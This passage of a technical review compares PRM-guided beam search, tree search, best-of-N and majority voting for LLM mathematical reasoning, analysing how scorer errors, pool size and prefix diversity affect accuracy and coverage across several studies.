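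The PRM is also less reliable on unusual text, because it was trained on ordinary solutions by the policy, which probably contained few blank steps or pointless remarks. A larger search tries more candidates, so it is more likely to find one that the PRM overrates, and selection then keeps that candidate. In another published example, a solution about a geometric series includes the claim that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The claim is irrelevant and false (the expansion is 0.498046875), but the PRM gave it 0.10, barely less than the 0.11 it gave the previous step.

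### Why looking ahead did not help

*Lookahead search* uses more computation for each score, because a path should be easier to judge when it is closer to its answer. The policy first extends each candidate by up to k further steps, always choosing the most likely next token. The PRM then scores the end of this continuation, and the candidate receives that score. With k = 0, this is ordinary beam search.

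Snell and colleagues tried lookahead with k = 1 and k = 3, and it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They counted the compute for N paths as N × (k + 1), so with k = 3, a budget of 256 allows only 64 paths. They attribute the worse results to both this extra compute per path and stronger exploitation of the PRM's errors. Comparing searches with equal numbers of paths, regardless of compute, would help to separate these two effects.

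Lookahead can't remove the PRM's errors because the score still comes from the same PRM. If the PRM overrates confident conclusions, running each path forward produces more conclusions that it will overrate. Lookahead also adds limited information, because the PRM was already trained to predict how completions turn out, and one continuation is weak evidence about how else the prefix could continue. The conference version adds that lookahead might do better with more computation or with a value model trained during tree search.

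### Reward models against a majority vote

The risk of sampling too much was known before PRMs were common. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported that accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter scorer rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell as the search began to find wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly.

Li and colleagues compared reward models with a *majority vote*, which returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies. They scored solutions with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and an 8-billion-parameter *outcome reward model*, which gives a complete solution a single score. They sampled ten solutions per question to set its difficulty, from level 1, where the policy got at least nine right, to level 5, where it got at most one right.

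These are the percentages of correct answers on the 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-3B and 128 samples per question. Best-of-128 here returns the highest-scored solution rather than taking a weighted vote.

| Level | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-128, outcome model | Best-of-128, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
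| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

Compared with the vote, the PRM lost 40 questions on the two easiest levels and gained 25 on the two hardest.

Part of this pattern follows from how the levels are defined. If the policy usually gets a question right, a majority vote is almost certain to be right too, and a scorer can hardly improve on it. If the policy almost never gets it right, the vote almost always fails. But the PRM's loss at level 1 is too large for this to explain. A randomly picked solution to one of those questions would be right about 90% of the time or more, so picking the solution the PRM scored highest out of 128 was probably worse than picking one at random.

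Li and colleagues also used MATH's own difficulty labels, which don't depend on the policy. On the easiest problems, the majority vote scored 93%, the outcome model 86% and the PRM 79%. On the hardest, the vote scored 37% and the PRM 46%.

The large losses on easy questions come mainly from MATH. On GSM8K, the PRM trailed the vote by 1.4 points at level 1 and beat it at every other level. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, both were right on all 46 questions in the two easiest levels. The outcome model, however, did worse than the vote at level 2 on all three sets.

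With Monte Carlo tree search, picking the highest-scored path still did worse than a plain majority vote on easy questions. Voting among the solutions the tree search found worked better on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

### Rare wrong answers with high scores

Li and colleagues also argue that reward models get worse at picking the right answer as samples accumulate. They found that as the pool grew, the chosen answer changed from right to wrong more often with every method, but the increase was larger with reward models than with voting. Coverage kept rising, but accuracy leveled off at about 30 samples.

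The evidence for an actual decline is weaker. With Qwen2.5-3B and the outcome model on MATH, best-of-N scored 64%, 67%, 66% and 63% at 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples. Five repeats of a similar experiment with the PRM scored between 61% and 70%, so the four-point drop from 32 to 128 samples could easily be due to chance.

To find out which mistakes the reward models scored too highly, they took the highest-scored wrong solution to each question and counted how often its final answer appeared among all the samples. For most questions, it appeared fewer than five times. They attribute this to reward models being trained on a limited selection of right and wrong solutions, which leads them to score unfamiliar mistakes inaccurately.

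This count would be more convincing if compared with how often wrong answers occur in general. If a policy is right 97% of the time, 128 samples contain only about four wrong solutions, so any wrong answer must be rare. The temperature experiment gives some further support. Raising the sampling temperature made the wrong answers more varied and lowered best-of-N accuracy, while the majority vote and coverage stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.9.

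Even a very rare mistake can lower accuracy if its score is high enough. Suppose 1% of solutions contain a mistake that makes the scorer rank them above all others, and the scorer ranks all other wrong solutions below the correct ones. Best-of-N is then right if the pool contains at least one correct solution and no overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.99^N − w^N, where w is the share of ordinary wrong solutions. The table compares an easy question, where 95% of solutions are correct (w = 0.04), with a hard one, where 5% are correct (w = 0.94).

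| Samples | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 96% | 18% |
| 16 | 85% | 48% |
| 64 | 53% | 51% |
| 128 | 28% | 28% |

The scorer makes the same errors in both columns, but accuracy peaks at two samples on the easy question and at about 35 on the hard one. On the hard question, extra samples help because they may include the first correct solution. On the easy question, the pool almost always contains a correct solution already, so extra samples mostly add chances of drawing the overrated mistake. As in the MR-BEN analysis, a larger pool hurts when the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong candidates.

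Even if the scorer overrated only one solution in a thousand like this, best-of-128 would get the easy question right just 88% of the time, about what the PRM achieved at level 1. Real scorers are less consistent. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that a reward model is also less likely to tell correct answers from wrong ones on harder questions, so the gains there would be smaller than in the table.

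The same reasoning may explain why, in the experiment by Snell and colleagues, beam search got worse on easy questions as it grew while best-of-N did not. Their best-of-N added up the scores for each final answer, so one overrated solution could not easily outweigh dozens of correct ones. Beam search can turn a rare mistake into a common one. A flaw that affects one first step in a hundred appears in 4% of pools of four, but in 92% of pools of 256. With four continuations per prefix, a flawed prefix whose descendants keep getting the highest scores can fill a pool of 256 in four rounds. Most of the final solutions then share its answer, so the weighted vote no longer protects against the error. Neither study traced individual paths to check this.

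### Grouping solutions by their answers

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called CRISP, short for Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 complete solutions. If they all give the same answer, the program returns it without using the scorer.
2. Otherwise the program groups the solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, so a rare answer needs far higher scores to win.
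3. It takes the best solution from each of the leading groups and cuts it off after its first few steps.
4. The policy writes new complete solutions from these prefixes. They join the earlier ones, and the program scores the groups again.

CRISP chooses prefixes only from finished solutions, unlike beam search. It also keeps every earlier solution, so one bad selection can't remove a correct answer from the pool.

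Over five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the PRM, CRISP averaged 76.8%, compared with 71.4% for tree search, 69.8% for beam search, 68.6% for a score-weighted vote and 65.2% for ordinary best-of-N. In a separate comparison on MATH, CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-N and fewer than half as many as beam search. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 67%, against 62% for best-of-N and 56% for beam search.

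With the PRM, accuracy fell from 78% to 75% without the grouping, and to 72% when the search built solutions step by step instead of completing them from prefixes. The first drop is about as large as the variation between runs, but the second is larger, so most of the measurable benefit seems to come from judging finished solutions instead of individual steps.

CRISP's preference for common answers can also be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues note that grouping works better when the policy often produces the correct answer. On the hardest questions, the correct answer may be rare.

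## How often the scorer discards every viable path: GSM8K and MATH

In February 2025, Yu, Li and Wang tested which candidates were viable at each selection and checked which ones the search kept. In about four out of five failed searches, the pool contained viable prefixes at some point, but the scorer ranked all of them too low to be kept. They published a revised version in 2026 as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Snell and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared the final answers of different methods, which can't show whether a failed search ever held a viable prefix.

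### The setup

Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies. For the OVM searches, they fine-tuned each policy on the training problems of the benchmark being tested and built the OVM from the fine-tuned policy. For the PRM searches, they fine-tuned the policies on part of the Math-Shepherd data and trained the PRMs on that data's step labels. Because the OVM and PRM searches used differently trained policies, their results are not a fair comparison of OVMs and PRMs.

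The test questions came from GSM8K and the usual 500 MATH problems. Two further settings tested DeepSeekMath on a MATH difficulty level that was left out of the training data. One left out level 4, and the other left out level 5, the hardest.

Yu and colleagues raised the beam width from 1 to 32 with eight candidates per kept prefix, so the pool grew from 8 to 256. Separately, they fixed the width at 8 and raised the pool from 16 to 128. In both experiments, they compared the search's coverage with that of an equal number of independent samples.

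### An early lead that disappears

On GSM8K, the PRM search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling when each produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it ended nearly 30 points behind. The OVM search trailed independent sampling by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH at 32 solutions. On MATH, it had fallen behind by four solutions.

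The same researchers give exact GSM8K figures for Mistral with an OVM in a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025):

| Coverage on GSM8K | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| OVM-guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |

Going from one solution to sixteen added 38 points for independent sampling but only 10 for the search, even though the search generated roughly eight times as much text. The search's sixteen solutions may all branch from a few bad early steps and fail together.

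Enlarging the pool at a fixed width of 8 didn't help either. Coverage stayed flat or fell, even though the search had more candidates to choose from and still finished eight solutions. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues) reports a similar problem with a different algorithm, modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. The algorithm's accuracy on GSM8K dropped as its budget grew.

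### Harder problems, larger losses

The table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost against independent sampling with DeepSeekMath. The last two rows are the settings with an unfamiliar difficulty level.

| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
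| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

(Weighted by the number of test problems at each level, the first five figures in the last column come to a loss of about 36 points on MATH, somewhat more than the "nearly 30" in the paper's text.)

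This is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search got worse on easy questions and did best on fairly hard ones, because they scored the single answer that each method returned, not coverage. On an easy question, 32 independent samples almost always include a correct solution and so do most searches, so there is little coverage to lose. On a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, 32 independent samples include a correct solution in 81% of cases (1 − 0.95³²), and a search that commits early to a bad prefix loses most of that chance. But the correct answer would appear only once or twice among the 32 samples, so a vote would usually select a different one. A search can therefore have lower coverage than independent sampling and still return the right answer more often.

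Yu and colleagues also conclude that unfamiliar problems make the losses worse. The OVM results support this, with losses 6.5 points larger at level 4 and 8.9 points larger at level 5 when training had excluded that level. For the PRM, the differences are only 2.3 and 1.3 points, too small to be strong evidence. However, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* that PRM scores were unreliable on reasoning unlike the training data.

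### Who loses the last viable prefix?

Yu and colleagues examined why OVM-guided searches with a width of 8 and a pool of 64 failed. They had the policy complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times in the other settings, and counted a candidate as viable if any completion reached the right answer. They classed a failed search as a *generation failure* if some round had no viable candidates, and as a *selection failure* if some round had viable candidates but the search kept none of them.

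| Setting | Policy | Generation failures | Selection failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | DeepSeekMath | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | DeepSeekMath | 18.8% | 81.2% |

These are shares of the failed searches, not of all searches. The follow-up's 84.0% coverage for Mistral on GSM8K, at the same width and pool, gives a rough overall rate. About 16% of searches failed, so the scorer discarded every viable prefix on about 13% of the problems. On MATH, the paper's graphs show coverage of about 55% at best, so the rate is roughly a third of the problems or more.

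A search that discards its last viable prefix in round three, for example, has no viable candidates in round four, so it meets both definitions. The shares add up to 100%, so presumably each search was classified by whichever event came first.

The small number of completions is a bigger worry. If the policy succeeds from a prefix one time in ten, all the completions will fail 19% of the time with 16 completions and 66% of the time with 4. A pool with a few weak but viable prefixes can therefore be misclassified as having no viable ones, which inflates the count of generation failures.

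Errors can also inflate the number of selection failures. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, each with a 2% chance of leading to the right answer. If each is tested with 16 completions, about 18 will be marked viable by luck. Whichever eight the search keeps, there is a 7.5% chance that none of them is marked viable, and the round then counts as a selection failure even though no better choice existed. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it probably accounts for some of the 77% to 89%.

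The split also covers only OVM-guided search. Yu and colleagues expected generation failures to be similar under a PRM because they considered generation and selection independent stages. The stages aren't fully independent, though, since the policy can only continue from the prefixes the scorer keeps.

They tested PRMs on the first selection of the search, drawing up to 128 opening steps per problem. They compared the scorers with an *oracle*, a hypothetical selector that always keeps a viable candidate if there is one. The oracle's success rose as the pool grew, because more problems had at least one viable opening. The success of the real scorers, OVM and PRM alike, rose only slightly, leveled off or fell. Keeping 16 candidates narrowed the gap to the oracle, but much of it remained. So PRMs can also discard every viable prefix, but it is unknown how much of the total failure of PRM-guided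 search this explains.

### Why rare viable prefixes are easy to lose

Yu and colleagues sorted the selections in unsolved problems into four groups by the share of candidates in the pool that were viable. Groups with smaller shares contained more of the selection failures. On MATH, the group with the most failures was the one where fewer than 20% of candidates were viable.

Much of this is arithmetic. Take a pool of 64 from which the search keeps eight. A random choice gives each candidate a 12.5% chance of a place. Compare it with a scorer that is four times better at this and gives each viable prefix a 50% chance, independently of the others:

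| Viable prefixes in the pool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice loses all of them | 88% | 76% | 58% | 32% |
| Scorer loses all of them | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Scorer loses all of them at some point in ten such rounds | 99.9% | 94% | 48% | 4% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every column. With eight viable prefixes, it can misjudge several and still keep one, but with only one, a single misjudgment leaves none. Hard problems tend to have few viable prefixes throughout the search, which places them on the left of the table, so the concentration of failures there does not prove that the scorer judges hard problems less accurately. Assuming that the scorer's errors are independent also understates how often it discards every viable path. If all eight viable prefixes use the same unusual method and the scorer gives that method low scores, it is as likely to discard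 all eight as it would be to discard one.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a search that uses no PRM and ranks prefixes by the policy's own estimated probabilities. In the paper's constructed case, the right next token has a probability of 1/C, and a search that draws C²/16 samples or fewer from each prefix discards the right path at least half the time. With C = 100, this happens even with 625 samples, although 100 samples would include the right token once on average. The search fails because there are a huge number of wrong tokens, each very rare. A few of them are sampled by chance, so the search overestimates their probabilities and keeps them in the beam instead of the right token.

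If the policy assigns the correct path the highest probability, dropping all tokens below a minimum frequency before ranking reduces the sufficient number of samples to nearly proportional to C. That is a strong assumption for hard problems. The construction also needs far more than C⁴ possible tokens, which is 100 million when C is 100 and well beyond any real vocabulary. The number of possible written steps is easily that large, so the mechanism may matter more for step-by-step search, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

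### Trusting the scorer less

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to save viable prefixes that the OVM ranks too low. The simpler one replaces the fixed cutoff with random sampling. The search draws its eight survivors using a *softmax* with temperature T, so a candidate with score v has a chance of being drawn proportional to exp(v/T). At a low T the search mostly keeps the top-scored candidates, and as T rises the candidates' chances become nearly equal.

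In the alternative, the policy completes each candidate once, and the OVM scores the completed text. The candidate's new score is λr + (1 − λ)v, where r is the score of the completion and v is the original score of the prefix. With λ = 1, only the completion's score counts.

The table gives the change in *selection accuracy*, how often the search keeps at least one viable prefix when the pool contains one. Figures are in percentage points relative to keeping the OVM's top eight, with DeepSeekMath as the policy.

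| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Softmax, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| One completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

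In the T = 10 row, sampling almost at random kept a viable prefix more often than the OVM's own ranking did in all four settings. OVM scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so at that temperature the best-scored candidate is at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst.

This could happen even if the OVM doesn't score viable prefixes lower on average, because its top eight may be too alike. Suppose the pool consists of eight prefixes with eight continuations each. If the OVM overrates one flawed prefix, that prefix's continuations can take all eight places, whereas a random draw would on average include continuations of five different prefixes. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their main result, since independent samples are as varied as the policy can make them.

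Random selection can't be the solution, because a search that ignores its scores isn't guided. The gains are also for single selections from pools that the ordinary search had produced. A full search using random selection would build different pools, and the study gives no coverage figures for one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* takes randomness further with a sampling method that can also backtrack, and proves that this method withstands scorer errors better.

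Completing each candidate once helped less in most settings, and it takes a lot of compute because the policy must finish 64 solutions in every round. This method worked best when the search ignored the prefix score. Because r comes from the same OVM, this suggests that the OVM judges finished solutions better than unfinished ones.

In the follow-up, the randomness of the selection depends on the scorer's uncertainty. The researchers gave the OVM an adjustable random component, which training makes small for text like the training data and leaves large for other text. The search draws a random setting, scores all the candidates with it, keeps the best and repeats until the beam is full. A prefix unlike the training data can therefore be kept even if its average score is mediocre. On GSM8K with Mistral, coverage was 87.5% with 8 solutions and 90.5% with 16, compared with 84.0% and 85.8% for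 the ordinary OVM search. With one solution, it was lower, at 67.8% compared with 75.4%. With 16, the method only matched independent sampling (90.8%), which needs no scorer and generates far less text.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a later attempt with PRMs, reports that uncertainty estimates worked well on held-out data similar to the training data. With ordinary instruction-following models, however, search using these estimates only matched standard beam search, and with reasoning models, results got worse as the search grew. This is probably because the search reaches text unlike the training data, where both the scores and the uncertainty estimates fail.

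### Coverage and the single answer

Yu and colleagues chose coverage because it is an upper limit on how often any method can pick the right answer from the solutions it has. When a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs or code that comes with tests, the user gets a right answer as often as that limit allows. For those tasks, 32 independent samples would have been the better choice in these experiments.

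On GSM8K, 16 independent samples include a correct solution for 90.8% of problems, but a user without a checker has to pick it out by a vote or with the same kind of imperfect scorer that misled the search. How the answer is selected can matter as much as the search itself. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), for instance, treats beam search that returns its top-scored path and beam search that takes a majority vote over its finished paths as two separate baselines.

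Results on single answers are mixed. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found no significant gain over best-of-N, but *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that search with a final weighted vote beat best-of-N. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek reasoning models and a 1.5-billion-parameter value model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces, which is much more training than Yu and colleagues tried. Yu and colleagues didn't vary the size of their scorers or training data, and say that increasing either might reduce the failures.

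Coverage also counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) found such solutions in all the models, datasets and search methods it tested, and changing the search method did little to reduce them. More attempts give more chances of a lucky right answer, which may explain part of independent sampling's lead at 32 solutions. The viability labels have the same problem, since a flawed prefix counts as viable if even one of its 16 completions reaches the right number by chance.

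## Tree search against best-of-N on 23 mathematics test sets

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (October 2025), Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi compared the single answers returned by tree search and best-of-N. None of their tree searches, which branch from partial solutions and include beam search, beat best-of-8 on average, and most used more compute. One of them, greedy best-first search, solved fewer than half of the problems.

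The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The test sets were 22 existing benchmarks and AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

### What each method assumes about the PRM

Greedy search here chooses among 6 or 20 proposals per step. If the PRM always ranked them correctly, the search could fail only when the policy proposed no good step.

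An adaptive sampler, which Cinquin and colleagues designed themselves, makes the same assumption but decides at each step how many proposals to draw. Let m be the highest score so far, f the score of the next proposal and c the cost assigned to drawing it. Another draw is worthwhile if the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

E[max(0, f − m)] > c

The *Gittins index* is the value of m at which the expected improvement equals the cost, and the sampler stops once its best score reaches it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement would be (1 − m)²/2, so a cost of 0.05 would give an index of 0.68 and a cost of 0.005 an index of 0.90. The true distribution is unknown, so the sampler starts with a nearly even one and updates it after each draw. One version fixes the cost at 0.05, while the other raises it as the budget runs down, so that it explores more at the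 beginning.

Beam search can tolerate noisier scores. Here it kept four prefixes and drew six continuations of each.

*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of every prefix it hasn't yet extended, whatever its length. It extends the highest-scored one with eight possible next steps, adds the resulting prefixes to the list and repeats until it reaches a final answer. The PRM's scores therefore have to be comparable between short and long prefixes.

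*Monte Carlo tree search* relies on the PRM only for finished solutions. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from the problem, the search follows branches with high average scores, but also gives rarely visited branches a turn.
2. At the end of the chosen branch, the policy adds new steps.
3. The policy completes the solution from there.
4. The PRM scores the completed solution, and the search updates the averages of all the prefixes on the path.

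Best-of-8 with the final step's score also needs the PRM to be right only at the end.

### A tie at a higher price

The table gives accuracy averaged over the 23 sets. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods set by set. Cinquin and colleagues treat values above 0.05 as insignificant. Token counts are relative to best-of-8.

| Method | Accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 | Tokens generated | Reached a final answer |
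|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, final-step score | 72.7% | – | 1.0 | 98% |
| Beam search, two scoring variants | 71.8%, 71.9% | 0.13, 0.19 | 2.5, 2.6 | 99%, 97% |
| Greedy, 6 proposals | 71.6% | 0.043 | 0.7 | 98% |
| Greedy, 20 proposals | 71.2% | 0.039 | 2.3 | 98% |
| Adaptive sampler, rising cost | 71.4% | 0.013 | 1.7 | 99% |
| Adaptive sampler, fixed cost | 70.5% | 0.012 | 1.1 | 98% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.99 | 10.9 | 98% |
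| Greedy best-first | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 8.0 | 53% |
| Greedy best-first, depth-adjusted | 48.1% | below 0.001 | 8.3 | 57% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Any of the 8 samples correct | 79.8% | – | 1.0 | 98% |

The greedy searches, the adaptive samplers and the majority vote were significantly worse than best-of-8, by one or two points, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not. The p-values for the greedy searches are just below 0.05, which is weak evidence when one method is compared with so many others. However, a second test, on the methods' rankings within each set, gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.009 for the greedy searches.

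The differences among the top methods are small enough to depend on a few questions. Every test set counts equally in the average, and one set, from China's 2024 university entrance exam, has only 14 questions. A single answer in that set changes the average by 0.3 points, while beam search trails by 0.8 or 0.9 points. The comparison also slightly favors best-of-8, because the table shows the best of six aggregation rules. Three of the other rules scored between 72.0% and 72.2%, about level with beam search.

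Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of one multiple-choice set, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8 and 43% to 55% for best-first search. The paper doesn't explain the low score, but a technical fault seems more likely than poor search. Without that set, Monte Carlo tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Across all 23 sets, Monte Carlo tree search scored higher than best-of-8 on ten, lower on eleven and the same on two.

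Greedy search with six proposals is an exception to the paper's statement that tree search requires substantially more compute. It used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. An equal token budget would have been a harder test for the other tree search methods, but the study doesn't include best-of-20, which would use about as many tokens as the beam search.

Search did best on the hardest questions, though the counts are small. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the eight samples included a correct answer for seven problems, and best-of-8 solved five. One of the beam searches solved nine, and Monte Carlo tree search solved eight. On AIME 2025, the samples included a correct answer for six problems. Best-of-8 solved four, and Monte Carlo tree search solved seven. So search can find solutions that eight independent samples miss, as Snell and colleagues' results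 on harder questions would suggest.

Cinquin and colleagues take the gap between 72.7% and 79.8% as evidence that the PRM often fails to identify a correct solution. This is partly right, but the three largest gaps, of 16 to 19 points, are on multiple-choice sets, where eight attempts can easily include a lucky guess. On GSM8K, the gap is 1.3 points.

Raising the number of greedy proposals from 6 to 20 didn't improve accuracy either. If the PRM ranked steps reliably, more proposals should have helped, unless the extra ones were no better than the first 6.

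### Why best-first search rarely finishes

Best-first search failed mostly because it didn't reach an answer. Only 53% of its searches finished (57% for the depth-adjusted version), although it generated eight times as many tokens as best-of-8. If unfinished searches count as wrong, roughly 87% of the finished ones were right. The finished searches were probably on easier problems, since their paths averaged five or six steps, compared with nearly ten for best-of-8.

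The paper reports these figures but doesn't explain them. A likely reason is that the PRM's scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer. An opening step that restates the problem contains little that could be wrong, so it can score 0.99. Suppose all eight opening steps score between 0.97 and 0.99, and the search extends the best one. If its continuations score 0.96, the search goes back and extends the second-best opening step.

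In the extreme case, where every longer prefix scores below every shorter one, the search must extend all the prefixes of one length before going a step deeper. If each prefix has eight continuations, the search would first reach a four-step answer at its 74th extension and a nine-step answer after about 2.4 million. Real scores are less regular, but even a mild tendency to score longer prefixes lower would use up a budget on short ones. Beam search avoids the problem because all the prefixes in its pool have the same number of steps.

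This explanation depends on the kind of PRM. In Snell and colleagues' example about daps and baps, the scores rose from 0.21 to 0.92 as the solution neared the answer. A PRM like that would push best-first search forward, perhaps too quickly. Plotting the Qwen PRM's average score by step number would show which way its scores push the search.

The depth-adjusted version multiplies the PRM's score by M − d, where M is the maximum depth and d is the prefix's depth. Its stated aim is to favor deeper prefixes, but as printed, the multiplier shrinks with depth and favors shorter ones. With M = 20 and equal PRM scores of 0.9, a first step would get 17.1 and a fifth step 13.5. Either the formula contains a misprint or the adjustment worked against its purpose, so the small improvement is weak evidence about whether a proper correction would work.

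*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of ranking all prefixes together. In the search it analyzes, prefixes stay on the list after the search extends them. The current top few already outscore everything the search passed over, so the next round can choose only from those prefixes and their new continuations. An overrated wrong prefix can therefore keep its place indefinitely and block a correct one below it. The best-first search in the 23-set study removes each prefix after extending it, so it can't get stuck in exactly this way, but an overrated prefix can still fill the list with overrated continuations.

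### Scores are weakest early in a solution

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well a step's score predicts whether the final answer is right. They used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable has only two values, here right and wrong. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

As a rough guide, if 72% of solutions are correct and the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.5 means that a right solution outscores a wrong one about 82% of the time. At a correlation of 0.37, this falls to about 73%.

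The graph measures distance from the end of a solution, and it shows that the PRM's scores are least informative early on, when the end is far away. Joo and Klabjan also read the result this way. The paper describes this as reliability that degrades "with reasoning depth", which is easy to misread as the PRM getting worse as a solution goes on, because depth normally means the number of steps already written. Unreliable early scores are a reason to keep many prefixes at the start of a search and prune harder later.

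Part of the decline would occur even with a perfect PRM. The study defines a prefix's value by whether any continuation can succeed, but the correlation uses only the continuation that the policy generated. Nearly every early prefix is viable, so a high early score is usually correct. If the policy later makes an arithmetic slip, that score still counts against the PRM. The decline is therefore good evidence that early scores predict the outcome poorly, but weaker evidence that they are inaccurate measures of viability.

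The figures for steps ten or thirty places from the end come only from long solutions, which tend to belong to harder problems. The correlations also pool different questions, so a PRM could do fairly well just by giving high scores to easy questions. Recognizing easy questions doesn't help a search, which compares candidates for the same question, so the 82% and 73% may be too high.

The scores were also less informative on unfamiliar problems. The PRM's training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, where the final-step score had correlations of 0.56 and 0.71 with correctness. On the other 21 sets, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.14 on CARP, a set of Chinese school problems translated into English, to 0.70 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Familiar and unfamiliar problems differed only within about 30 steps of the end. At earlier steps, the correlations were similarly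 low for both.

Beam search did not win even on MATH, a familiar test set where the final-step score was most informative. The variant that ranks paths by the latest step's score reached 86.7%, compared with 88.2% for best-of-8 and 89.1% for Monte Carlo tree search.

### Searches that beat best-of-N in 2026

The 23-set study tested one policy, one PRM and small budgets. The policy was also so strong that best-of-8 scored above 90% on seven of the sets, which left little room for improvement. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses.

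Song and colleagues tested five policies with several PRMs in February 2026, and the most accurate method depended on the policy and the PRM. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 paths. The last column of each group shows their own method, described below.

| Policy | Math-Shepherd PRM: best-of-N | Beam | Their method | Qwen PRM: best-of-N | Beam | Their method |
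|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.9 | 46.3 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.1 | 69.9 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 88.8 |

With the older Math-Shepherd PRM, beam search scored lower than best-of-N for four of the five policies. With the Qwen PRM, which the 23-set study used, it scored higher for four of the five. Both methods improved with the stronger Qwen PRM, but beam search improved more. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gained 13 points and best-of-N gained 5. With the Qwen PRM, beam search led by about five points for the two weakest policies and had no lead for the strongest. The policy in the 23-set study was a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, so a near tie would fit this pattern.

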